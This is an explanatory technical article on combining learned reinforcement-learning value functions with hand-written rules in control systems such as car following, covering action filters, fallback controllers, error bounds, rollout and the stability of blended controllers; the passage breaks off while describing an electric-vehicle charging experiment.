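# Combining Learned Value Functions with Hand-Written Rules in Control Systems

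## Learned value functions, hand-written rules and the ways to join them

A control system, such as a thermostat, autopilot or cruise control, repeatedly measures the condition of a machine or process and picks an action, often many times a second. Engineers traditionally write the controller, the part that picks the action, by hand as formulas and conditions, but they can also train it. Reinforcement learning methods improve a program's choices by scoring their results, which can come from a simulator, a real machine or records of past choices. Many of these methods produce a learned value function, which is fitted to data or simulation and estimates future reward.

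These estimates can be badly wrong, so designers often add rules to catch the mistakes. A rule here is a condition or an action written by a person or, lately, an AI coding agent, rather than a function fitted to data. A hybrid controller is one in which both the learned estimates and the rules influence the action. It is not guaranteed to perform better than either part alone, because rules can be wrong too, and a rule that prevents one failure can cause another.

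### A car following a car

In car following, one car drives behind another in a single lane, and the controller sets only the speed of the car behind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as an early and fairly simple use of reinforcement learning in driving. The example is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The state is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. Here those numbers are the gap between the cars, the follower's speed and the leader's speed. For example, the gap might be 60 metres, with the follower travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the leader at 20. An action is a command the controller can give. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes a planner for urban driving that has five actions, each a level of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A policy is a way of choosing an action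 in any state.

After each action the controller receives a reward, a single number, and a person decides what it depends on. In *TreeIRL* the reward is a weighted sum. The weights are small for discomfort (0.05 for jerk, 0.2 for acceleration) and for keeping roughly to the speed limit (0.1), and much larger for collisions and clearance from other vehicles (10 each). So a trained controller contains a good deal of human judgement before anyone adds a rule. A discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. *TreeIRL* uses 0.99, so a reward one step ahead counts for 99% of its value and one a hundred steps ahead for about 37%.

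The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the controller can expect from there on, if it follows a given policy π:

V^π(s) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The Q-value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the same total when the controller first takes action a and only afterwards follows π. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives in this form:

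Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of (max Q\*(s′, a′))

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In an invented example for the state above, holding speed earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value −3, because a hard stop becomes more likely. Gentle braking earns −0.2 because it is less comfortable, and leads to a state with value −1. The Q-values are then 0 + 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97 for holding and −0.2 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.19 for braking. A greedy controller, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, brakes. It needs no further planning because the Q-values already include future rewards.

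### Why the value is only an estimate

A controller with exact Q-values for the right reward would need no rules, but nobody has those values for a real car. Dividing the gap to the car ahead into half-metre steps up to 200 metres, and both cars' speeds into steps of half a metre per second up to 40, gives 400 × 80 × 80 states, or 2.56 million. A computer can easily store a table of that size. Adding the gap and speed of one more car ahead raises the count to about 82 billion, and most of those entries would stay empty however long the car drove. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces the grid with a single list of continuous numbers that combines the measurements of all the vehicles.

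Designers therefore fit a function, usually a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Training pushes its output for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, which is the reward received plus γ times the network's own best estimate for the next state. Learning estimates from other estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. With a table and a known model of the system, repeated updates converge on the exact values. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists assuming that this convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

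Approximation error is the gap between the learned and true optimal values at a given state or action. Suppose the network correctly values braking at −1.19 but values holding speed at −0.9, which is about 2 too high. The greedy controller then holds its speed while closing on a slower car.

Some error comes from the network's limited capacity. One set of weights must cover billions of situations, so improving the fit for some can worsen it for others. Even extensive training does not remove this problem. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, trained a network to evaluate positions and choose moves. But Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the program does not play the network's moves directly, because approximation errors make them too inaccurate. Instead, it searches many moves ahead and uses the network to evaluate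 the positions at the end of the search.

The data are also sparser than their volume suggests. A record of careful driving may hold millions of steps but almost none in which the follower accelerates hard ten metres behind a slower car. The network still returns a value for that action. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) treats valuing such unseen combinations of situation and action as the key challenge in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record with no further trials.

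Conditions in use may also differ from those in training, which is what distribution shift means here. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change. For the car, these would be the situations in which a drive begins, how the radar reports the gap, how the brakes carry out an order, the grip of the road, and the reward itself. Confusingly, papers on offline learning often use the same term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy that training produced, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. That difference can arise even when the road hasn't changed, and it is the problem of sparse data again.

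Maximisation makes all of this worse. Suppose that five actions have the same true value, −2, and that each estimate carries an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The controller takes the highest of the five estimates, which is about −0.8 on average. In general, the expected maximum of several noisy numbers is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values, which Murphy calls maximisation bias. A greedy controller therefore tends to choose actions whose values the network overestimates, and bootstrapping then copies the inflated values into the estimates for earlier states. One remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two value functions and uses one to choose the action and the other to score it. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, such measures help only slightly when the data are fixed, because no new trial exposes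 the mistake.

### Five places where a rule can enter

Hand-written car following is much older than the learned kind. A standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model, which *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) uses to simulate human drivers. It computes a desired gap:

desired gap = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

Here v is the follower's speed, Δv the speed at which it is closing in on the car ahead, s₀ a minimum distance, T a time headway, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared, the formula gives a desired gap of about 84 metres for the car in the example. The actual gap is 60 metres, so the model brakes. Anyone can read this rule and check the arithmetic. But a person chose the constants, and the formula does not account for a lorry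 about to pull out two cars ahead.

Designers can bring rules of this sort to bear on a learned value function at five points.

The most direct way to join them is an action filter, also called a shield or safety filter, which checks each action before the car carries it out. If the learned controller orders an acceleration that would leave too little room to stop, the filter substitutes the mildest braking that leaves enough. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) leaves an action unchanged if it satisfies the safety constraint and otherwise searches for the closest action that does. That filter is learned, so not all action filters are hand-written rules.

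A fallback controller temporarily replaces the learned controller instead of editing individual actions. For example, when the gap to the car ahead shrinks too fast, a monitor disconnects the learned controller and the Intelligent Driver Model drives until the gap has recovered. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe the three parts required: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them. The aim is to combine the speed or economy of the first controller with the reliability of the second. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) cites a provably stable but energy-inefficient robot-arm controller as a typical fallback.

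The fallback has to take over while the system is still in the safe region, the set of states from which the fallback provably avoids failure, given a model of the system. Suppose one car follows another, both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower takes half a second to react. If the follower is travelling at 25 metres per second and the leader at 20, the follower needs a gap of about 31 metres to avoid a collision when the leader makes an emergency stop. On a wet road, where both can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres. A monitor that switches to the fallback at 35 metres therefore works on dry asphalt but switches too late on a wet road. The monitor also gives no protection if it reads the same faulty radar as the learned controller. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because both parts fail at once for the same reason.

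The rule can also adjust the Q-values and leave the choice to the greedy step. While the leader's brake lights are on, the controller subtracts 2 from the Q-value of every action except braking. This is gentler than a filter but also weaker, because an action with a large enough overestimate can still be chosen. In the example, the penalty lowers the mistaken Q-value for holding speed from −0.9 to −2.9, so the controller brakes. If the network had given holding speed a value of +1, the controller would have held speed despite the penalty.

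Alternatively, a hand-written rule controls the vehicle and a learned part improves on its output. For example, if the Intelligent Driver Model outputs braking of 1.3 metres per second squared, the learned part can adjust that figure by at most 0.5 in either direction. *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) follows this plan, using an existing car-following model as the base and training the adjustment. The adjustment must be limited because the learned part could otherwise cancel the baseline entirely.

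Lastly, a rule can shape the training signal. During training, the car loses an extra point for every step it spends less than two seconds behind the leader. The finished controller doesn't contain this rule, only a value function that the penalty has shifted in the right direction if training went well. Murphy describes how extra rewards can misfire. A football-playing program that earns points for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. An extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if, on each move from s to s′, it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ that scores states. The terms then cancel along any route, leaving only a constant fixed by the starting state, so the extra reward changes only the learning. The two-second penalty doesn't have this form because it is meant to change which policy is best.

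Real designs mix these. The autopilot supervisor in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) starts from the autopilot's command and considers seven candidate adjustments, one of which is to make no change. It scores each by a Q-value plus a guidance term, rejects those that fail hand-set tests, and keeps the autopilot's command if every other candidate fails. Blending is a partial takeover, in which the car executes a weighted average of the learned action and the trusted one. With a weight of 0 or 1, it becomes a plain switch between them. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) contrasts its own method with four others in current use: action replacement, weighted sums, learned corrections to a fixed safe policy, and penalties in the reward.

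### What "more robust" can mean

Claims for hybrids usually take the form that they are more robust, and the word covers at least three different quantities.

One is average performance under distribution shift: run the controller on dry roads, wet roads and ice, and take the mean reward. Another is the worst case. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, write the classical aim as choosing the policy π that maximises the lowest expected total reward over a set 𝒫 of possible dynamics:

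max over π of (min over P in 𝒫 of J(π; P))

J is the expected total reward when the world behaves according to P. The worst-case result depends on who chose the set 𝒫 and what they left out. If 𝒫 covers every degree of wetness but omits radar faults, a controller can have an excellent worst case and still have no protection against a radar fault. Wibowo and colleagues therefore argue that any claim of robustness should name the changes tested.

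The third quantity is the number of constraint violations, such as moments spent too close to the car in front. Chen and colleagues treat these as a cost, separate from reward, and require its expected total to stay within a budget. Because the budget limits only the expected total, a controller can meet it with 999 trips without violations and one with many.

A hybrid can do better than other controllers on one of these measures and worse on another. The following scores for three controllers are invented to illustrate this (higher is better, except in the last column).

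| Controller | Dry | Wet | Ice | Average | Worst | Violations per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 60 | 60 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 3 |
| Learning alone | 90 | 84 | 15 | 63 | 15 | 12 |
| Hybrid | 78 | 72 | 36 | 62 | 36 | 1 |

The hybrid has the fewest violations. Its average is slightly lower than that of learning alone, perhaps because its filter brakes every time another driver cuts in. Its worst case is more than twice as good as that of learning alone, but the rules alone do better still, perhaps because the hybrid's takeover comes too late on ice. An experimenter who tested only the hybrid and learning alone would miss the rules' advantage in the worst case.

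The experimenter therefore runs three controllers on the same test cases: rules alone, learning alone and the hybrid. Comparing the hybrid with learning alone measures what the rules add, and comparing it with the rules alone measures what learning adds. The test has to run in closed loop, so that each action the controller takes changes the next state. Replaying a recorded drive would not work, because a follower that brakes earlier meets situations that the recording does not contain. The three runs can still share the starting state, the leader's behaviour and the random disturbances.

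The rules-only and learning-only controllers used for comparison need to be chosen carefully. A filter cannot drive a car by itself, so the rules-only controller also needs a complete hand-written controller, such as the Intelligent Driver Model. The learning-only controller is harder to define if the filter was already running during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to cooperate with it and avoid needless overrides. Switching the filter off at test time leaves a policy that never had to act without it during training. A fair comparison would use a second policy trained from the start with no filter.

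## How value errors become bad actions, and which of them rules remove

A three-way comparison measures how the controllers performed in the cases tested. If the errors in the learned values have a known maximum size, we can also prove a bound on how badly a controller will perform in untested cases. This bound describes the worst case, so a real controller may perform far better.

### The cost of a repeated mistake

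Suppose the learned value function differs from V\*(s), the value of state s under the best possible policy, by at most e in every state. A greedy controller with a model of the next step scores each action as its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state it leads to, so each score is off by at most γe. The controller can therefore choose an action that is up to 2γe worse than the best one, because the best action may score γe too low and the worse one γe too high.

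It can make the same mistake on the next step, where the loss counts for γ times as much, and on every step after that. The total is 2γe × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives the classic bound:

V\*(s) − V^greedy(s) ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the limit is 38. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the result to Singh and Yee, who published it in 1994.

An invented example comes close to this limit. A car is too near the car ahead. It can drop back without penalty or stay close for a penalty of 1.8 per step. Both states have a true value of 0, because the car can always drop back without penalty and incurs none afterwards. Suppose the network assigns a value of +1 to being close and −1 to being at a safe distance. Staying close then scores −1.8 + 0.95 × 1 = −0.85, and dropping back scores 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95. The controller therefore stays close at every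 step, for a total discounted loss of 1.8 / 0.05 = 36. If the network had overvalued both states by 1, the controller would have dropped back, so the harm comes from errors that differ between the actions being compared.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that for any number of states there are problems in which the loss equals the bound, so improving the formula requires further assumptions. But the bound is often too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so a loss limit of 38 excludes nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which the bound allows a 198% loss from a 1% value error at γ = 0.99. It calls the bound "pessimistic but finite", although any controller's loss is finite when rewards are bounded.

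In practice, nobody can measure e without knowing V\*. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) gives a version of the bound that instead uses the Bellman error, the largest change in any value between two successive rounds of exact updates. If the last round changed no value by more than 0.1 and γ = 0.95, every value is within 1.9 of the truth and the greedy controller loses at most 3.8. With e = 1.9, the classic bound would give 72. The designer still has to find the largest change over all states, and a sample of states can miss it.

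Training can compound the problem. Many methods alternate between estimating the values of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. For this process, *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives a long-run limit of 2γe / (1 − γ)², where e is the error in the current policy's values. With the same numbers as before, the limit is 760.

### Looking further ahead

A controller can reduce its dependence on the learned values by planning H steps ahead with a model. It adds up the modelled rewards for those steps and uses the learned value only for the final state, as AlphaZero does in its search. Most such controllers execute only the first action of the plan and then replan at the next step, a method called model predictive control.

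The bound for this method follows from the classic one. Bertsekas points out that looking H steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with a better value function, namely the solution of an (H − 1)-step problem that has the learned values at its end. Each of those steps multiplies the largest possible error by γ, which leaves γ^(H−1) × e. Substituting this for e gives:

loss ≤ 2γ^H e / (1 − γ)

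With γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the limit falls from 38 for one step to about 24 for H = 10 and about 3 for H = 50.

The bound in *Plan Online, Learn Offline* has a different denominator, 1 − γ^H, which gives about 3 for H = 10 and 0.17 for H = 50. The paper describes a controller that executes only the first action of each plan, but its proof follows the plan to the end and then applies the same bound again from the state reached there. The proof therefore fits a controller that executes all H steps before replanning. Such a controller incurs the error in the learned values once every H steps, whereas one that replans at every step can incur it each time.

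A variation on the car example shows that the difference is real. Dropping back again has a reward of 0, but each step of delay now has a reward of −1.1. All true values are 0, but the learned value is 1 too high for the state nine steps after the car drops back and 1 too low for the state ten steps after. With H = 10, dropping back now scores 0.599 × (−1) = −0.60. Delaying one step and then dropping back scores −1.1 + 0.599 × 1 = −0.50, and longer delays score worse, so the highest-scoring plan is to delay once. A controller that carries out the whole plan loses 1.1. A controller that executes only the first action faces the same choice at the next step, delays again, and never drops back. It loses 1.1 / 0.05 = 22, which is within the limit of 24 but far above 3. The form with 1 − γ^H therefore cannot hold for controllers that replan at every step, although *Learning Off-Policy with Online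 Planning* (2020) and *TD-M(PC)²* also state it. Replanning is still the usual practice because a car that followed a fixed sequence of 50 commands could not respond when the leader braked.

Both forms assume a perfect model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* adds terms for model error and for plans that fall short of the best one. Suppose that rewards are at most 1, values are at most 20, and the model's probability for any set of next states is within one percentage point of the truth. Before the common multiplier is applied, the value error contributes 0.95 at H = 1, 0.60 at H = 10 and 0.08 at H = 50, while the model error contributes 0.19, 1.5 and 3.5. A longer plan therefore relies less on the learned values and more on the model.

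With an accurate model, planning can get good results from a value function that fails when used greedily. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* trained one for a simulated humanoid that had to stand up from the floor. Greedy use of the learned values gave poor results, but planning 64 steps ahead with the same values, and no other reward, made the humanoid rise steadily. This improvement was larger than the bound for a controller that replans at every step would suggest. At the discount factor used, 0.99, that bound falls only from 198e for greedy use to about 105e for 64-step planning. The experimenters then enlarged the humanoid's head so that the learned values no longer suited its body, and longer plans reduced the resulting loss in performance.

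In planning, rules can also exclude whole plans. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2025), in *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions*, put a learned value at the end of a short plan that must satisfy constraints set by the designer. The learned value helps to rank the plans that satisfy them.

### What an action filter removes, and what it costs

An action filter excludes single actions. Its effect on the worst case follows from a standard identity, the performance-difference lemma, which compares any two policies μ and π:

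V^μ(s) − V^π(s) = expected value of Σ γ^t (V^μ(s_t) − Q^μ(s_t, a_t))

The sum runs over the states s_t and actions a_t that occur when π is in control. Each term is the value lost by letting π choose one action and then handing control to μ. The identity holds because the difference in value between the policies in one state equals the loss from the current action plus γ times the expected difference in the next state. Applying this relation again at each later state gives the sum.

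The filter bound that follows is an original derivation from this lemma, not a published theorem. Take μ to be the best possible policy and π a controller that picks the permitted action with the highest learned Q-value. Suppose that the learned Q-values of permitted actions are wrong by at most e′. Suppose also that in every state the best permitted action is worse than the best action overall by at most d. The loss on one step then has two parts. The filter costs at most d by removing better actions, and the controller loses at most 2e′ by choosing wrongly among the actions left. Adding up the discounted steps gives:

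loss ≤ (d + 2e′) / (1 − γ)

The table works this out for γ = 0.95.

| Case | Largest error on permitted actions (e′) | Largest cost of the filter (d) | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Well-placed filter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Overcautious filter | 0.2 | 2 | 48 |

The first limit is 40, not 38, because this controller reads Q-values directly, so γ doesn't shrink the error before the comparison. In this example, a filter that cuts the largest error from 1 to 0.2 lowers the limit if d is below 1.6.

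These figures are bounds on loss, and the actual losses could be well below them. A controller with the overcautious filter might therefore still do better than one with no filter.

*How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves a closely related result without the estimation error. If a reduced set of actions always contains one within ε(1 − γ) of the best, some policy restricted to that set loses at most ε. With d = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 2, which is the filter's share of the 10 in the table.

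The two parts of the bound separate the errors that a filter removes from those it does not. In the earlier car-following example, the network valued holding speed at −0.9 when the true value was −2.97. A filter that forbids holding speed while the car is closing in removes this error without ruling out the best action, which was braking. But if the network also overvalues harsh braking, and the filter permits harsh braking, that error remains. A rule can also forbid the best action. If it prohibits braking whenever another car is close behind, the controller has to hold its speed, which loses 1.78 in value on that step.

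A filter that causes a large loss in a few states may still cause only a small loss overall, because the lemma weights each state by how often the controller visits it. If the overcautious filter loses 2 on only 5% of steps (weighted by the discount) and nothing on the rest, its average loss is 0.1, and the limit drops from 48 to 10. A designer therefore needs to know both how often a rule intervenes and how large a loss each intervention can cause.

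Both d and the loss are measured in reward, which can make a useful filter look bad. If the reward gives too little weight to collisions, the policy that maximizes it takes too many risks, and a filter that prevents those risks increases the measured loss. This is one reason to count constraint violations separately. The bound also does not cover weighted averages of two controllers, which can produce an action that neither would have chosen.

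### Simulating a rule to score actions

Rules can supply the values themselves. In rollout, the controller simulates a hand-written policy, called the base policy, to score each available action. For the following car, a simulator applies each candidate acceleration for a single step, lets the Intelligent Driver Model drive for the rest of the simulated trip, and adds up the discounted rewards. The controller executes the acceleration with the highest total and repeats the procedure at the next step.

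The base policy can also be learned. According to Bertsekas, the name "rollout" comes from the backgammon program TD-Gammon, whose 1996 version simulated games with its own learned player and played much better as a result.

Rollout is attractive because it guarantees that the new policy does at least as well as the base policy from every starting state, as *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out. This follows from the performance-difference lemma, with μ as the base policy and π as the rollout policy. The base policy's action is among the candidates, and its score is exactly V^μ(s). The winning action scores at least as much, so no term in the lemma's sum is positive, and the base policy cannot be better than the rollout policy.

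This argument requires that the candidates include the base policy's own action and that the base policy be a fixed way of choosing an action in each state. Some hand-written methods instead build a complete plan from wherever they start, and may build a quite different one a step later. For these methods, *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) adds the condition that the best of the plans the method completes after a step must be no worse than the plan it replaces. Without this condition, rollout can do worse than the method it started from.

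For systems without randomness, *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) extends the guarantee to problems with constraints on the whole trajectory. It also shows that the controller can limit its search to a set of states that the base policy never leaves. This is useful when the designer already knows where a hand-written controller is safe.

Simulated scores also have to be accurate. In a system with randomness, each score is an average over a limited number of runs. *AlphaRank* (2024), which applies rollout to choosing the best of several simulated designs, guarantees improvement only with a certain probability when the scores are noisy. Suppose that the base policy's action is worth −1.6 and an alternative is worth −1.7, and that the total from a single run has a standard deviation of 1. With 25 runs for each action, the worse one gets the higher average score about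 36% of the time. With 2,500 runs each, this happens about once in 5,000 comparisons.

More runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose it assumes a dry road when the road is wet. In the earlier example, the car needed a gap of 31 metres to be safe on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. At 55 metres, closing at 5 metres per second, it has almost five seconds to spare in the simulator but only one second in reality. The Intelligent Driver Model would brake immediately, because its desired gap is 84 metres. Rollout may instead hold speed a little longer, which is dangerous on the wet road, if that earns more reward in the simulator.

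*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives an upper limit on the difference between a simulated value and the real one. Over H steps, the limit is H(H − 1)/2 times the model's error on a single step. That error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones. With an error of 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is about 12, compared with a maximum possible total of 50 if rewards are at most 1. The limit grows roughly with the square of H because an early mistake changes every later state.

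The lemma also bounds the loss from simulator errors. If every simulated score is within δ of the true value, the chosen action can be worse than the base policy's action by up to 2δ, and rollout can lose up to 2δ / (1 − γ) compared with the base policy, which is 4 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. A rule that keeps the base policy's action unless another one scores at least 2δ higher restores the guarantee. The controller then passes up small improvements, and the rule works only if δ covers all the simulator's errors, including those on the wet road.

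### Why value error is a poor guide to control quality

All these limits increase with the size of the value error, but in practice a less accurate learned value function can lead to better actions than a more accurate one.

Large errors in the Q-values may do no harm, because a greedy controller chooses correctly as long as the best action has the highest estimated value. If the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than twice the largest error, the errors cannot change the choice. In the car-following example, the true gap between braking and holding speed was 1.78, so errors below 0.89 would have been harmless.

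Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, measured both the error in the learned values and the resulting policy's loss relative to the best policy, on a problem small enough to solve exactly. An administrator can reboot one machine per step in a network where computers fail at random and each failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. With one server and up to six clients, the learned values had a relative error of 12%, yet the resulting policy was optimal. In a ring of eight machines, the value error was about 10% and the policy loss was 6%. An older method that minimised squared error had a value error of 12% and a policy loss of 9% on the same ring. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, the classic bound would have allowed a loss of up to 380% for a 10% value error. The comparison covers only small networks because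 nobody could compute the true values for larger ones.

Bertsekas's explanation, which covers many control problems, is that near the best value function, the loss shrinks faster than the value error. For example, if a car's gap differs from the desired one by x, a correction u changes the deviation to x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The minimum total cost is 1.618x². If the learned estimate is 2x², which is 24% too high, the greedy controller removes two thirds of the deviation at each step. Its actual total cost is 1.625x², only 0.4% above the minimum.

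This works only when the learned coefficient is close to the correct one. If the deviation x doubles at each step without a correction, the lowest possible cost is 4.24x². A controller that learned a coefficient below 1 instead of 4.24 would correct so weakly that the deviation would keep growing, and its cost would be infinite.

Small average errors can also produce bad control. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits given data. *Proxy Functions for Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Alibekov, Kubalík and Babuška, 2019) reports that formulas found this way could approximate a value function with a very low mean squared error and still produce a very different and worse policy, because they missed small details of the function's surface. Neighbouring states often have nearly equal values, so an error that barely affects the average error can reverse their order.

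They then stopped trying to match the values and searched for a formula that only had to score the best next state above the others the controller could reach. They generated 30 formulas for each of two simulated tasks, tested each formula from 100 random starting states, and compared the results with those of a conventional value function built from triangular pieces. The median improvement over the conventional function was 5% for swinging up a pendulum and 82% for positioning a steel ball with electromagnets. The improvement on the ball task was largely due to small ridges in the conventional function, which stopped the ball short of its target. These percentages don't measure improvement over the earlier formulas, which had fitted the values closely.

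A formula of this kind ranks next states but no longer estimates long-run reward, so the size of the difference between two scores isn't meaningful. In a hybrid, a filter that forbids actions still works with this formula, but a rule that subtracts 2 from a Q-value doesn't, because the designer can't tell whether 2 is a large or negligible penalty.

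## Blending a learned controller with a trusted one

A designer who blends a learned controller's actions with a trusted controller's can give the learned one less weight if they doubt it. The weight still needs to be chosen carefully, because averaging two good controllers can produce a bad one.

### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

A controller stabilises a system if it returns the system to its target state from any starting state. In *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved that averaging two controllers can make a system unstable even when each one stabilises it alone.

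A small invented example shows how this happens. Let x and y be the deviations of two parts of a machine from their targets. With the learned controller alone, each step changes them as follows:

next x = 0.5x + 4y, next y = 0.5y

With the trusted controller alone, the roles are reversed:

next x = 0.5x, next y = 4x + 0.5y

The learned controller's matrix has rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), and the trusted controller's has rows (0.5, 0) and (4, 0.5). A linear system settles at its target if every eigenvalue of its matrix is smaller than 1 in size, and here all the eigenvalues are 0.5. Starting from x = y = 1, the learned controller first drives x up to 4.5, but after ten steps x is down to 0.08 and y to 0.001. The trusted controller does the same with x and y swapped.

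If the machine responds linearly, averaging the two commands also averages the two matrices. The result has rows (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), with eigenvalues 2.5 and −1.5. From x = y = 1, both deviations grow 2.5-fold at each step and exceed 9,500 after ten steps. Under either controller alone, one deviation affects the other but not the reverse, so the disturbance dies out, whereas in the blend each affects the other and the disturbance grows. Reducing the learned controller's weight hardly helps, because the system is unstable at any weight between about 1.6% and 98.4%.

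Blending two stabilising controllers cannot make a one-dimensional linear system unstable. Each controller multiplies the deviation by a number between −1 and 1, and the average of two such numbers lies in the same range. Blending is also safe for fixed linear controllers that use a single command to correct two deviations, such as a car's acceleration for its gap and speed. With a third state variable, such as a lag in the engine, the blend can be unstable. If all three eigenvalues are 0.6 under one controller and −0.6 under the other, an equal blend has two eigenvalues of size 1.04, which is above the stability limit of 1.

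The theorem covers systems with at least two state variables and as many independent commands as variables. For nearly any linear controller and any fixed weight between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that stabilises the system on its own but makes the blend unstable. The exceptions are controllers that multiply every deviation by the same factor. (The theorem as printed excludes only a factor of zero, but a lemma in its proof excludes the others.) Because the proof uses a second controller chosen to make the blend unstable, it does not show how often ordinary pairs fail.

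Blending two controllers is provably safe if both shrink the same measure of distance from the target at every step, because every blend then shrinks it too. But if one controller is a neural network, a designer would have to verify that it does this in every state. Earlier work required that the two controllers' actions never differ by more than a fixed amount. Li and colleagues object that the actions may diverge when the state is far from its target, and that blending two controllers that already agree has little benefit.

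### A weight that only decreases

Their remedy lets the weight on the learned action fall but never rise. They model the system as a known linear part plus an unknown remainder f:

next state = A × state + B × action + f(state, action)

The trusted controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix that would minimise the total of squared deviations and squared actions if f were zero. The learned controller is a black box that returns an action for each state.

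At each step, the system executes λ times the learned action plus (1 − λ) times the LQR's action. The weight λ starts at 1, which gives the learned controller full control. At each later step, the method leaves λ unchanged if the system is exactly at its target. Otherwise, it calculates a candidate weight from the data so far and sets λ to the smaller of the candidate and λ − α, where α is a fixed amount. If that value is zero or negative, λ becomes 0 and the LQR has full control from then on.

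The candidate weight depends on how useful the learned controller's departures from the LQR have been. After each step, the gap between the linear model's predicted state and the actual state reveals f. The method uses these gaps to estimate which corrections the LQR needed, and compares them with the corrections the learned controller proposed. The candidate weight is near 1 if the two match and near 0 if they are unrelated.

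With α = 0.01, λ reaches 0 within about 100 steps unless the system reaches its target first. The LQR then controls the system alone, so the system is stable in the long run if the LQR can stabilise it. For the LQR to do so, f must be zero at the target and change slowly with the state. For example, suppose that in the linear model the LQR at most doubles a deviation and then shrinks it by 10% per step, and that its matrix has size 1. Then f must change by no more than 2.5% of any change in the state.

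The state can still grow a lot before it settles. In the matrix example, if λ falls by 0.1 per step, y rises to about 5,600 times its starting value before the trusted controller brings it down. If λ falls by 0.5 per step, the peak is about 18. Under the learned controller alone, neither deviation would exceed 4.5. A gradual handover is more dangerous here than an abrupt one because the system spends longer under an unstable blend.

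Li and colleagues also bound the competitive ratio, which is the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of f. This bound holds only if f is small and the learned actions are close to the best ones. The bound improves as the final value of λ rises, but λ falls to zero unless the system first reaches its target exactly. In a system with continual disturbances, the method therefore eventually stops using even an excellent learned controller.

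### A balancing pole and a charging garage

Li and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. They used four pretrained controllers and an LQR that they deliberately gave a poor model, with twice the true mass for both the cart and the pole. They varied the pole's starting angle and ran ten tests for each setting.

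The learned controllers had lower costs than the LQR when the pole started almost upright, but higher costs when it started far over. Two of the four learned controllers became unstable at large angles, while the adaptive blend still stabilised the pole. The blend's costs were a compromise between those of the learned controller and the LQR, so it did not beat both everywhere. The proof requires a minimum decrease in λ at each step to ensure that the LQR takes over, but the tested version instead limited the decrease to a maximum of 0.2.

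The second experiment simulated a garage with five electric-vehicle chargers sharing a 6.6-kilowatt line, using records from a real garage with 54 chargers. The controller divided the power among the five chargers every five minutes. It earned reward for delivering energy and lost it for electricity costs and for cars that left without a full charge.

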